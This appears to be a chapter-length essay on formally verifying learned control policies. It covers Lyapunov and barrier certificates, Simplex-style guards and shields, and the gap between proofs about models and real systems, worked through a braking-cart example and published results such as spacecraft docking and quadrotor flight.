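A barrier function doesn't prove that a system reaches its goal, since even a cart that never moves can have one. To prove that a system gets there, engineers use a Lyapunov function *V*, which is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system moves, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. If *V* fell by ever smaller amounts, the system might keep getting closer without arriving. Proofs of arrival in a limited number of steps therefore require *V* to fall by at least some fixed amount ε at every step.

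It is undisputed that such conditions imply safety or stability. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) proves this for four kinds of task in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The hard part is finding a suitable function for a particular policy and checking that the function meets the conditions in every state.

### Docking a spacecraft

One way to find the certificate function is to train a second network to represent it. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to a simulated 12-kilogram spacecraft that has to dock with another. Its speed limit is 0.2 metres per second, plus about 0.002 metres per second for every metre between the two spacecraft.

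Policies trained with ordinary reinforcement learning docked in all 4,000 of their simulated runs, but did not always keep to the speed limit. Those with two layers of 16, 32 and 64 neurons kept to it in 30%, 5% and 100% of runs respectively, with no obvious pattern. Docking took 50 steps or more on average, so a direct proof would have had to chain at least 50 copies of the network.

Mandal and colleagues instead looked for a single function *V* that would prove both arrival and safety. They chose two levels, β and a higher one α, and required three things:

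- *V* is at most β in every starting state.
- *V* is at least α in every unsafe state.
- From any state outside the goal where *V* is at most β, the next step lowers *V* by at least ε.

If *V* starts at or below β, it stays there until the spacecraft docks, so the spacecraft never enters an unsafe state. *V* also has a lowest possible value, so it can't keep falling forever, and the spacecraft must eventually dock. But the team set β to 1 and ε to one in ten million, so if *V* could fall as low as −10, for example, the proof would allow docking to take up to 110 million steps.

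They trained the policy and the certificate together and passed both to Marabou, a verifier descended from Reluplex. When Marabou found a state that broke one of the conditions, they added that state and others near it to the training data and tried again. In this basic form, only one of 25 attempts succeeded within 12 hours. They then fixed the values of *V* by hand in the goal and in the unsafe region, so that the network had less to learn. This worked for starting squares up to six metres across. To cover larger squares, they first trained a policy and certificate for a small region, then used the region where that policy was proved safe as part of the goal for the next policy. With five policies and a simple rule for switching between them, they covered a square 22 metres across. The fastest attempt took about 5.7 hours.

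The result was impressive for its time, on a task that earlier methods could not verify, but the team had to shrink the problem considerably. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper, describes the original task, in which the spacecraft starts up to 150 metres away and the policy has two layers of 256 neurons. The verified policies had layers of 20 neurons, and the 22-metre square covers less than 1% of the original starting area. The companion paper also reports several attempts to compute reachable sets for the spacecraft, all of which failed.

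Certificates have since become easier to find, at least for systems described by simple formulas. In *LLM2Cert*, a language model proposes a formula for the certificate and, if the task needs one, a formula for the policy. Automatic solvers check the conditions, and the language model tries to write a Lean proof of any that the solvers can't settle. *LLM2Cert* verified 81 of 105 systems, and 22 of those needed Lean. The policies in these tasks can be very simple. In the worked example by Cao and colleagues, each of the two commands is −*x*/(1 + *x*²), where *x* is one of the system's two variables. This helps control engineering but does little to support premise 3, because an engineer who has a one-line policy with a proof doesn't need a trained network. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) still lists finding certificates for larger systems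 among the main obstacles to deploying learning-based control.

### Repairing a policy that fails

When a proof fails, engineers have a policy that they can't certify but may not want to discard. They can retrain it on the counterexamples, but retraining changes the policy's behavior everywhere and may create new failures. Blocking the last unsafe command may not help, because a cart that is already too close to a barrier and moving too fast will hit it whatever the next command is.

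ReachECO, the method that *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* introduced in November 2026, changes only the commands that cause the trouble. It works on a special type of learned controller that divides the states into cells and gives the same command throughout each cell. For the cart, one cell might contain all states with *d* between 10 and 10.5 metres and *v* between 4 and 4.2 metres per second. The method has four steps:

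1. The program computes reachable sets forwards until one of them runs into an unsafe state.
2. It looks for a different command that would avoid the danger. If every command comes too late, it goes back one step and looks there.
3. It collects these corrections and searches for a single set of commands that satisfies all of them, changing as little as possible.
4. It patches the affected cells and resumes the forward computation from the earliest step that the changes affect.

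If ReachECO returns a repaired controller, it is certified under the model. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. In a cruise-control task, where a car follows another that drives at constant speed, ReachECO repaired all five controllers and certified them for unlimited time. The certificate covered about 96% of the states in which the car was closing in on the one ahead but braking could still prevent a collision. With only the definition of a collision as safety information, the repair took about 19 seconds and changed roughly 13% of the cells. Performance also improved in this task, with the average reward rising from 2,434 to 3,861.

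In another task, a simulated car's controller had completed 1,000 random runs without a failure, but the reachability analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells and certified the controller in 42 seconds. Nobody knows whether the original controller was unsafe. The violation may have existed only in the overestimated sets, but 1,000 runs were too few to rule out a rare failure.

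### What verifiers could handle by 2026

The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters, but it classifies images, and the properties to be proved concern small changes to an image, in some cases to a single pixel. Over such a small range, most of the network's ReLUs may stay on or stay off, which leaves the verifier few cases to split. A control certificate, by contrast, has to hold over the whole range of states. The competition's nine control-certificate tasks have between two and six state variables. In another control benchmark, on the stability of a small drone, a second network approximates the equations of flight, so a proof applies only to that approximation.

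*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, published in July 2026, also lists mostly tools that analyse one decision at a time. Only three of the approaches in its main table cover whole trajectories. Tools based on bound propagation, such as α,β-CROWN, scaled better than exact solvers as the number of questions about a policy grew. These comparisons used ordinary networks trained for aircraft collision avoidance, formation flying, pole balancing and a simulated moon landing. The survey could not compare tools for trajectories because researchers have no standard set of test problems for them.

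Its most striking runtimes are for enumeration, which aims to find every state where a policy chooses an unsafe action. On a task where an aircraft avoids others by climbing or descending, exact enumeration took 6,352 seconds (about an hour and three quarters). PREMAP, an approximate method, found 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds. A method based on sampling found about the same share in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. On a formation flying task, PREMAP took almost 11 minutes to find 79% of the unsafe region.

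These approximate results are useful for debugging because they show engineers where to retrain a policy or add protection. They can't show that the policy is safe, because the unsafe states that the program missed could be the ones that cause an accident. A safety argument needs an approximation that includes every unsafe state, even if it also includes some safe ones. Even exact enumeration on this task covers only single decisions, so it has the same limitation as the 2017 proofs.

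The survey also identifies types of policy for which methods are still immature:

- **Recurrent policies** have an internal memory, which helps when the sensors don't reveal the full state. A cart without a speed sensor could estimate its speed from the last few distance readings. The verifier then has to work out which memories can actually occur. If it includes impossible ones, it will report failures that could never happen.
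- **Multi-agent systems** have too many combinations of states. If one vehicle can be in 1,000 states, ten vehicles can be in 10<sup>30</sup> combinations. Checking each vehicle's policy separately is much easier, but it isn't clear when that is enough to show that the whole group is safe.
- **Transformers**, the type of network behind current language models, use functions that don't break up into straight pieces as a ReLU does, and they process histories of varying length. The 2026 competition included two transformers for recognising images, but their designers had cut them down to two or three layers, and the changes to each image were tiny.

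### Provable policies and useful ones

Proofs about the policy itself only partly support premise 3, which is about useful learned policies. Engineers have a reasonable chance of obtaining a closed-loop proof in minutes or hours if the network is small and has no memory, the system has only a few state variables, and its equations of motion are known. If the proof fails, they may get a counterexample or even a repaired policy. The cart easily meets these conditions.

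These are mostly systems that conventional control design can also handle. Where reinforcement learning is most attractive, there is usually no suitable model for a verifier to use. Faster computers are of limited help because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. If a program divides each variable into ten intervals, six variables give a million cells and 12 give a trillion. ReachECO repairs a type of controller that has learned to make a simulated humanoid walk roughly as well as conventional networks do, but its certified repairs are all for systems with few variables.

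There are exceptions, because a learned policy can be useful for other reasons. The ACAS Xu networks were attractive because they saved memory, and the motion of two aircraft in level flight is simple enough to analyse. Engineers can also make more policies provable by designing them for proof from the start, for example by using smaller networks, rounding the inputs or dividing the states into cells. This seems to be the most promising use of direct proof. But nobody is close to a closed-loop proof for a policy that drives through city traffic using cameras, so there premise 3 has to rely on a guard.

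## Guarding a policy that has not been proved safe

To rely on a guard, engineers prove that the guard works and assume nothing about the policy, which may output any command. This proof is often much easier than a proof about the policy, because a guard only has to separate safe commands from unsafe ones and doesn't have to find the best one. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) says guards are popular in autonomous systems because verified AI controllers are hard to build for complex systems.

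### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the best-known design, Simplex, in 2001. A high-performance controller that nobody has to trust normally runs the plant. Engineers have verified a simpler backup controller, which performs less well. A switching rule transfers control to the backup before the high-performance controller can do any damage. Crenshaw (2008), Sha's doctoral student, sums up Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms, keeping the safety of one and gaining the features of the other. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper, gives neural networks as an example of the hard-to-verify techniques that belong in the high-performance controller.

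*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with a list that has to be sorted. One program is fast but unverified, and another is slow but proved correct. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, then checks in a single pass that they are in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

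A controller's commands are harder to check than a sorted list because there is often no quick test of whether a command is correct. Sha instead checks the state that the command would lead to. If the backup could still recover from that state, the command is harmless. The set of such states is the recovery region. It is smaller than the set of permitted states, and Foo compares switching only at the edge of the permitted states to braking just before the car hits the wall. In Sha's method, engineers use a Lyapunov function to find a region that the plant never leaves once the backup is in control.

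Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example from conventional software. Its normal flight controller was new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws developed for the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft is supposed to stay within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

### The cart's guard

For the cart, the backup is the brake, and the recovery region contains every state in which the cart can stop before the barrier. Let *T* be the length of a step, *A* the rate of acceleration and *b* the rate of braking. A cart that accelerates for one step travels *vT* + *AT*²/2 and ends with speed *v* + *AT*. From that speed it needs a further (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*b*) to stop. The guard therefore allows acceleration only if

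*d* ≥ *vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*b*)

and otherwise brakes. With *v* = 10 metres per second, *A* = 2 and *b* = 5 metres per second squared, and *T* = 0.1 seconds, the three terms are 1, 0.01 and 10.404 metres, so the limit is about 11.41 metres. (At exactly the limit the cart could stop just touching the barrier, so engineers would measure *d* to a line slightly in front of it.)

The cart needs only 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, but a guard that started braking only when the cart was 10 metres from the barrier would be too late. If the cart accelerated when it was 10.5 metres away, then after the step it would be 9.49 metres away and moving at 10.2 metres per second. Even with full braking, it would then hit the barrier at about 3 metres per second.

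The proof that the rule works is by induction. The claim is that the cart has room to stop at the start of every step, or in symbols that *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*). This must hold when the cart sets off. If it holds at the start of one step, it also holds at the start of the next:

- If the cart accelerates, the guard has already checked that the distance left after the step is at least the new stopping distance.
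- If the cart brakes, its stopping distance shrinks by exactly as far as it travels, so it still has room.
- If the cart comes to rest during the step, it has travelled *v*²/(2*b*), which is no more than *d*.

The cart never moves backwards, so if it is not past the line at the end of a step, it did not cross the line during that step. The claim therefore holds forever.

The network does not appear anywhere in this proof. It could have 20 neurons or 20 billion, and its weights could change every night.

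The rule is also as permissive as a safe rule can be under this model, because it forbids acceleration only when accelerating would make a collision unavoidable. A cart at rest may move forward if it has at least 1.4 centimetres left, so the guard hardly interferes with the task of getting close.

### Shields computed backwards

Few systems have such a simple formula. If the model has a finite number of states, a program can find the recovery region by working backwards from the unsafe states. Könighofer and colleagues use this method to compute shields.

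Suppose the cart's track consists of cells, and its speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step the cart either brakes, which lowers its speed by one, or accelerates, which raises it by one up to the maximum. It then moves at the new speed, and it must always have at least one cell left. The program proceeds as follows:

1. It marks the states in which even braking leads straight to a collision. These are speed 2 with one cell left, and speed 3 with one or two cells left.
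2. It marks the states in which even braking leads to a marked state. At speed 3 with three cells left, the cart would brake to speed 2 and move two cells, which leaves it at speed 2 with one cell. The program has already marked that state, so it marks this one too.
3. It looks for more such states, finds none and stops.

All unmarked states are safe, and the shield allows only actions that lead from one safe state to another. At speed 2, for example, the cart may accelerate only if it has at least seven cells left, so that it has four left at speed 3.

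When the surroundings can also act, the program treats them as an opponent. It marks a state if, whatever the agent does, the surroundings can respond in a way that leads to a marked state. In Könighofer and colleagues' example, a delivery drone is next to a building, and the wind may push it sideways as it flies north or east. If the wind could push it into the building whichever direction it flies, its current position is already dangerous. The running time grows in proportion to the model's size, and engineers can shrink the model by leaving out details that don't affect safety, such as the temperature or the drone's destination. Könighofer and colleagues say that current methods can handle billions of states, though real applications may need far more.

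For a shield with a risk limit, the program works out the lowest probability of disaster that the agent could still achieve after each action. Suppose an action carries a 5% risk of hitting a building, and the agent could then continue with a further risk of at least *x*. The total is 0.05 + 0.95*x*. A limit of 5% allows the action only if *x* is zero, and a limit of 3% never allows it. (As the four-step thought experiment showed, this kind of limit applies afresh at each step and does not bound the risk of the whole mission.)

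A pre-shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, and a post-shield replaces any unsafe action the policy chooses. Könighofer and colleagues used pre-shields in both of their drone simulations, which ran on small grids. The agent earned a reward for delivering the package and lost some for every collision and step. In the test with a hostile second drone, the shielded and unshielded agents ended up with similar rewards, but the shielded one learned in a fraction of the time. The shield handled the hard part of the task, which was avoiding the other drone.

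In the windy test, collisions during training became rarer as the risk limit fell from 5% to 3% to zero. The agents with limits of 3% and 5% learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded agent and the one with a limit of zero. So a moderate guard can improve a policy, at least on a grid where an exact model is available.

### Correcting a command as little as possible

Many controllers choose from a continuous range of commands, such as any amount of throttle. For these controllers, a safety filter based on a control barrier function looks for the safe command closest to the one the policy chose. This helps avoid needlessly abrupt corrections, such as replacing a slightly excessive command with full braking.

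Suppose the cart can now choose any acceleration *u* from −5 (full braking) to 2 metres per second squared. Let *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*), the barrier function from the direct proof, which is the room the cart would have left after an emergency stop. This room shrinks at a rate of *v*(1 + *u*/*b*). The filter requires that rate to be at most α*h*, where α is a constant that engineers choose, so the limit falls as the cart runs out of room.

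At 10 metres per second, with α = 1 per second, the filter works like this:

| Distance to the barrier | *h* | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 metres or more | 14 metres or more | 2 (no restriction) |
| 20 metres | 10 metres | 0 |
| 15 metres | 5 metres | −2.5 |
| 10 metres | 0 | −5 (full braking) |

If the policy outputs an acceleration of 2 at 15 metres, the filter changes it to −2.5, but it would leave an output of −3 unchanged. With α = 4, the filter would not act until 13.5 metres and would then have to brake much more sharply. The calculation assumes continuous correction, so a controller that acts ten times a second needs some extra margin, as in the cart's original rule.

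When a system takes several commands at once, such as a drone's thrust and rotation, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the nearest safe combination. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) note in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* that a barrier function is straightforward to use once engineers have one. Finding one that remains valid when motors and brakes have limited power is difficult.

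If a neural network represents the barrier function, someone also has to check that the function is valid. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, propose checking it during operation, and only for states the system could soon reach. A grid with 100 points per dimension has a trillion points in six dimensions, while a single path through the same space needs only about 100. Their monitor needs no access to the policy, but it must finish each check before the next observation. If it observes a vehicle every 0.1 seconds and the vehicle takes two seconds to stop, it must check the next 2.2 seconds within 0.1 seconds so that it can raise a warning while there is still time to stop. They tested the monitor on a simulated satellite rendezvous.

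### Restricting learning to proved actions

Fulton and Platzer first describe a controller that may choose between several actions under stated conditions, together with the equations of motion, and prove in a theorem prover that no sequence of allowed choices leads to a collision. The proof doesn't determine which allowed action is best, so they use reinforcement learning to choose among them. They call the method justified speculative control.

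A tool derives two monitors from the proved model. The controller monitor tests whether the proof covers a proposed action in the current state. The model monitor tests whether the system's last movement matched the model's equations. As long as the movement matched, the learning program may choose only from the proved actions. The safety theorem, which assumes an accurate model, covers training with any learning algorithm. It also covers the finished policy if that policy has a known safe fallback.

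They tested the method on a simulated car that follows another and can brake, accelerate or hold its relative speed. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the policies from all 12,848 starting states in which a collision was avoidable:

| Outcome | With the guard | Without the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed into the car ahead | 0 | 10,492 |
| Fell too far behind | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Followed steadily | 473 | 72 |

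Fulton and Platzer's figures show more than five times as many cases of falling behind with the guard as without it, although they write that there were significantly fewer. The guard prevented every crash, but in most cases the car fell behind the one ahead instead. The guarded car followed properly from fewer than 4% of the starting states. The guard is probably not the main cause of this poor result, since the unguarded policy followed properly from under 1% and the learning algorithm was very basic.

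When the model monitor detects a mismatch, Fulton and Platzer's program takes the unusual step of allowing the policy any action, because a proof based on a wrong model no longer justifies the restrictions. A Simplex system would instead hand over to its backup. Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the policy for returning to conditions that the model describes. When random shifts in position affected half of all steps, this reduced the number of starting states that led to a crash from 41 to 34. A regulator would probably find it hard to accept a guard that stops restricting the policy when something unexpected happens, although a backup designed with the same wrong model might do no better.

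### A quadrotor under a low ceiling

All these designs need a recovery region, and computing one on a grid of states soon becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Yun and colleagues avoid the grid in their method, PS2-RL, which they published in June 2026:

1. Engineers prove that a simple controller can keep the system within a small set of states, such as those close to hovering.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a backup policy to bring the system back to this set as quickly as possible without breaking the safety limits.
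3. In service, a program simulates the backup policy from the current state at every decision. It uses the result to work out which commands would keep a safe return possible, and a filter picks the one closest to the main policy's command.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the main policy with this filter already in place.

Nobody has to verify the learned backup policy in advance. If the policy is poor, it can return from fewer states in simulation, so the filter becomes more restrictive.

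In the main experiment, a simulated quadrotor had to fly a vertical loop while turning a full somersault. Ten numbers described its position, velocity and orientation. The loop reached 3.5 metres, above the safety limit of 3 metres, so the quadrotor could not follow it exactly without breaking the limit. Yun and colleagues trained each method ten times and tested each resulting policy on 1,000 flights.

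| Method | Flights that stayed below the limit | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL | 100% | 0.59 metres |
| PS2-RL with a conventional backup | 100% | 1.34 metres |
| Model predictive shielding, which also simulates a backup | 100% | 1.99 metres |
| Filter with a hand-derived barrier function | 100% | 3.71 metres |
| No guard, high penalty for violations | 99.9% | 1.14 metres |
| No guard, low penalty for violations | 47.3% | 1.00 metre |

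PS2-RL followed the loop more closely than the policies that were free to break the limit. Much of the improvement came from the learned backup, which could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for the conventional one. Close to the ceiling, the figures were 69.3% and 35.5%. The high penalty also worked fairly well, with a worst violation of only 4 millimetres, but it had no proof of safety and still failed on about one flight in 1,000. PS2-RL took 0.62 milliseconds per decision on a graphics processor, which is fast enough for a real drone that can carry similar hardware.

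The proof relies on strong assumptions. The equations of motion must be known and deterministic, and the commands must enter them linearly. The quadrotor must start in a state from which the backup can return, and the controller must act often enough to keep it safe between decisions. The simulation also gave the policy the quadrotor's exact position and speed. Yun and colleagues list uncertain dynamics, limits that depend on cameras or similar sensors, and hardware tests as future work.

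Even so, this supports premise 3 much better than the direct proofs do. The main policy can be a network of any size, and the task was difficult for conventional control.

### The price of caution

The most common complaint about guards is that they are over-cautious. A guard has to reject every state from which the backup can't recover, including those the policy could have handled. Suppose the cart has a second brake that only the network uses, and both brakes together slow it by 8 metres per second squared. From 10 metres per second, the network could then stop within 6.25 metres. But the backup needs 10 metres with the ordinary brake, so the guard requires at least 10. Mitsch makes a similar point about shields in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*. Shields limit learning to options that engineers have already designed and verified, so any better technique the policy discovers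 outside those options is lost.

The remedy is a better backup, or more than one. In a simpler experiment by Yun and colleagues, a vehicle had to stay in its lane while following a path that left the lane. Replacing the conventional backup with a learned one cut the typical sideways error from 0.97 to 0.53 metres, and both versions stayed within the limits on every run. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) treats the description of the backup's recovery region as the main constraint on a good switching rule, and mentions designs that combine several backups to reduce caution.

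Some of a shield's caution comes from how it models the surroundings. A shield designed for hostile traffic must allow for manoeuvres that no real driver would attempt. Assigning probabilities to those manoeuvres lets the vehicle move more freely, but the guarantee then depends on the probabilities. People may reasonably disagree about how to balance freedom of movement against the strength of the guarantee, but the choice is explicit in a shield, whereas it is implicit in training with a reward function.

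### Having no safe action left

A guard is useless if it rejects every available action as unsafe. The induction proof shows that this can't happen with the cart, because braking is always safe if the cart had room to stop one step earlier. Filters built around a backup have the same advantage. Yun and colleagues' filter always permits at least the backup's command inside the recovery region.

The system lacks this protection if it starts outside the region or if something the model left out, such as a wet road, pushes it out. Könighofer and colleagues recommend defining a fallback for these cases, such as a fixed action (braking or landing, for example) or the least dangerous action available. That is sensible, but the proof doesn't apply outside the region, so a safety case would need separate evidence that the fallback does more good than harm.

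Some systems have no recovery region under a strict specification. Könighofer and colleagues note that a drone may be unable to rule out a collision with other aircraft that behave very irregularly. A car in dense traffic can have a similar problem if braking to avoid the vehicle in front would cause the one behind to hit it. The guard only exposes a conflict in the specification, which would remain without the guard. Engineers then have to accept some risk or keep the vehicle out of such traffic.

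### Handing over at a bad moment

A backup that works well in steady conditions may still fail if it takes over during a violent manoeuvre. The switching rule therefore has to test the exact state in which the backup would start, including position, speed and rotation. It must also allow for the time the check takes. If the cart's guard could check only every half second, its limit at 10 metres per second would rise from 11.41 to 17.35 metres.

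The guard can also switch too often. Suppose the cart is 11.40 metres from the barrier at 10 metres per second, and the network always outputs acceleration. The guard brakes for one step, which slows the cart just enough for the rule to allow acceleration on the next. After that, the guard has to brake for 19 steps in a row. This keeps the cart from hitting the barrier but is unpleasant for a passenger. In other systems, repeated switching can be dangerous, since two controllers that are each stable on their own can make a plant unstable when control passes back and forth between them. Engineers can prevent this by limiting the number of switches or by keeping the backup in control for a while, and they have to include that restriction in the proof.

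The controllers can also share information to help avoid unnecessary handovers. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), the safe controller in a variant called Neural Simplex passes limited information to the complex one for this purpose.

### Policies that rely on their guards

A policy that trains behind a guard may never learn to be safe by itself. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from the trained quadrotor policy, no flight stayed below the height limit. The reward measured only how closely the quadrotor followed the loop, and the loop rose above the limit, so the reward gave the policy no incentive to stay below it. Könighofer and colleagues count simpler rewards as a benefit of shielding, since an agent doesn't have to learn what the shield already enforces.

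This matters if the guard can break down. Suppose its computer fails once every 100,000 hours and stays down for an hour each time. If the policy would cause a collision only once in 1,000 hours without the guard, and the failures are independent, a collision happens about once in 100 million hours. If the policy needs the guard to prevent a collision every few minutes, nearly every guard failure leads to one, or about one collision in 100,000 hours. A safety case for such a policy can't count the policy as a second layer of protection.

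When Yun and colleagues trained a quadrotor without the safety filter and added it afterwards, all flights remained safe, but the quadrotor followed the loop 41% to 45% less accurately than when it had trained with the filter. Using a post-shield during training can also interfere with learning, because the policy may be rewarded for an action that the shield chose. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action that the system actually took.

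Developers can compromise by training the policy with the guard while also reducing how often the guard has to intervene. Mitsch considers frequent interference undesirable and proposes making the monitor's conditions part of the reward, so that the policy scores higher when it keeps a larger safety margin. Developers can then switch the guard off in simulation and measure how often the policy fails without it. The failure rate would be useful evidence for a safety case, though not a proof.

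### What a regulator would license

In this design, permission to run the policy depends on the guard, the backup and the model behind them. Assurance credit is the weight that a safety case may place on one component behaving correctly. The policy needs none for the claim that the cart never hits the barrier. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same arrangement, in which assurance relies on a simple, verified safe controller once nobody can justify running the learned one.

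Sha describes a precedent from aviation, a flight control system in which the autopilot meets level A of the software standard but the guidance system that steers it is too complex to meet anything above level C. The system as a whole still has to meet level A. Sha's other example is a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

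An assessor would have to check more than the switching rule. Sha lists three properties that engineers need to verify: faults in the untrusted software must not corrupt the backup or the switching software, the backup must always run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault that the safety analysis considers. A network that shares a processor with its guard could violate the first two by overwriting the guard's memory or using up its computing time. Sha's team therefore worked on putting the trusted part on its own hardware. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers must design the switching rule for each use, so the work must also be repeated for each product.

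The policy still needs some testing of its own, because the guard covers only what is in its specification. It doesn't ensure that the cart reaches its destination or that the ride is comfortable. These failures are usually less severe, so they can be allowed more often and need much less testing. If the cart is allowed to fail to arrive once in 1,000 hours, about 3,000 hours without such a failure are enough to show that it meets this limit. The guard's proof can therefore support the claim that would otherwise need billions of hours of testing, and ordinary testing can support the rest. After retraining the policy, the manufacturer would have to repeat the 3,000 hours but could keep the proof.

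## Whether a proof about a model holds for the real system

The proof of the cart's guard assumes that the brake slows the cart at 5 metres per second squared. A computer can check every step that follows from this assumption, but not whether the real brake slows the cart at that rate. Premise 4 requires the model to match the real system closely enough, and critics of program verification argued decades ago that no proof could establish such a match.

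### Proofs about programs and proofs about machines

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that the idea of proving programs correct rests on an ambiguity. An algorithm is a logical structure, so mathematicians can prove things about it. But a program running on a computer is part of a physical process, and people can learn how a physical process behaves only from experience. Fetzer concluded that proof could not, even in theory, fully guarantee what a program will do.

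Ten computer scientists replied angrily to Fetzer in the letter *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They said he was attacking a straw man, because researchers in the field had never promised an absolute guarantee about a program running on hardware. In a response printed with the letter, Fetzer distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract structures, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is never conclusive. The two sides' positions were fairly close. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten, later wrote in a column quoted on a blog by egdaylight that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent.

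In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) argues that the objection works only against someone who wants to give up testing. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel with a full proof of functional correctness, still test the code that the proof takes for granted, the kernel's speed, and whether its interface is what people wanted. The bugs that testers found in CompCert, a verified compiler, were in its unverified parts.

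Fetzer's objection does not defeat the argument for verifiable guarantees, because the argument involves only relative verification. The guarantees hold relative to a model, and somebody has to support that model with measurements.

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) explains how a proof about a model can fail to hold for the real system. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The station had detected its own radar signals reflected from the risen moon, which the designers had not foreseen. The officers who assessed the report doubted it, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time. Proving the software correct would probably not have exposed the problem, because the model used in the proof would have left out the moon. Smith points out that the program and its specification are both written in terms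 of the model, so a proof that they agree shows only "relative consistency". Mathematicians have a precise theory of how descriptions relate to models, but there is no such theory of how models relate to the world.

Smith also gives more ordinary examples. Some traffic lights detect vehicles by their metal and can miss bicycles, which contain too little of it. At one junction, the cross traffic got a green light while a tractor was only halfway across, because the timing assumed faster vehicles. Smith expects modelling to work best where the relevant objects and properties are regular and well defined, as with the flight paths of aircraft approaching an airport. A cart on a straight track is even easier to model, but the model can still be wrong.

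### The cart on a wet track

Suppose rain halves the braking rate to 2.5 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second, the guard still allows acceleration when the cart is 11.41 metres from the barrier. One more step of acceleration leaves the cart 10.40 metres away at 10.2 metres per second, and the guard then brakes continuously. Braking at rate *b* over a distance *d* reduces the square of the speed by 2*bd*, here 2 × 2.5 × 10.40 = 52. The square of the speed was about 104, so the cart hits the barrier at √52, or about 7.2 metres per second, even though the proof is correct and the guard worked as designed.

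Engineers can restore safety by proving the rule for the worst braking rate they consider credible. With 2.5 in place of 5, the limit at 10 metres per second rises from 11.4 to 21.8 metres. The proof also covers better brakes, because a cart that slows faster than expected stops in a shorter distance. Engineers therefore don't need to know the braking rate on a given day, as long as they know a rate that it never falls below.

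The cost of this caution depends on how bad the worst case is:

| Assumed braking rate (metres per second squared) | Acceleration limit at 10 metres per second | Highest speed from which the cart can stop in 50 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.4 metres | 22.4 metres per second |
| 2.5 | 21.8 metres | 15.8 metres per second |
| 1 | 53 metres | 10 metres per second |
| 0.5 | 105 metres | 7.1 metres per second |
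| 0 | The cart may never move | 0 |

The permitted speed varies with the square root of the braking rate, so halving the rate lowers the speed by only 29%, which may be acceptable. The last row assumes that the brake might not work at all. No real brake could do worse than that, but a guard based on this assumption would never let the cart start. Somebody has to decide whether ice, spilled oil and worn brake pads are plausible enough to allow for, and the proof doesn't help with that decision.

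### Whether the problem has only moved

People disagree on the same question about guaranteed safe AI, the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues that combines a world model, a specification and a verifier. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as one method among several but objects that this proposal has only moved the problem "around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Other critics add that engineers already use formal methods on self-driving car software, yet no such car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

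Ammann, of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. It has to over-approximate reality, which means including everything the real system might do, even if it also includes things the system would never do. For example, a model could require a temperature to stay below 50 degrees without specifying the exact temperature. The cart's model can likewise allow any braking rate of 2.5 or more without assigning a probability to each rate.

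Moving the problem can be worthwhile if the new problem is easier, so the objection is weak in the cart's case. Instead of working out what a network with thousands of weights would do in every state, an assessor now has to check whether the brake always achieves 2.5 metres per second squared, which a mechanic can measure.

The objection is much stronger where the worst case differs greatly from ordinary behaviour, as with the pedestrian at the kerb who might step into the road at any moment. If engineers assume that pedestrians usually stay on the pavement, the car can drive at normal speed, but the model is no longer sound. Some critics doubt that anyone can find a model both sound and tight enough to be useful for the systems that matter most. Ammann partly concedes this. She recommends the approach for fields with a solid scientific basis and no chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids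 and supply chains, but not for problems that depend on what individual people do.

One of Ammann's examples shows that a model can be useful without a guarantee. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation. The hardest part to simulate was the bat's soft rubber hitting the ball, which the engineers approximated with three extra springs. This was good enough for the robot to play well, but nobody has proven a bound on the approximation's error. Ammann suggests watching for deviations while the robot plays and switching to a backup controller if they occur. That is enough for a game, but a proof about a dangerous machine would need a bound on the error.

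### When the sensors are wrong

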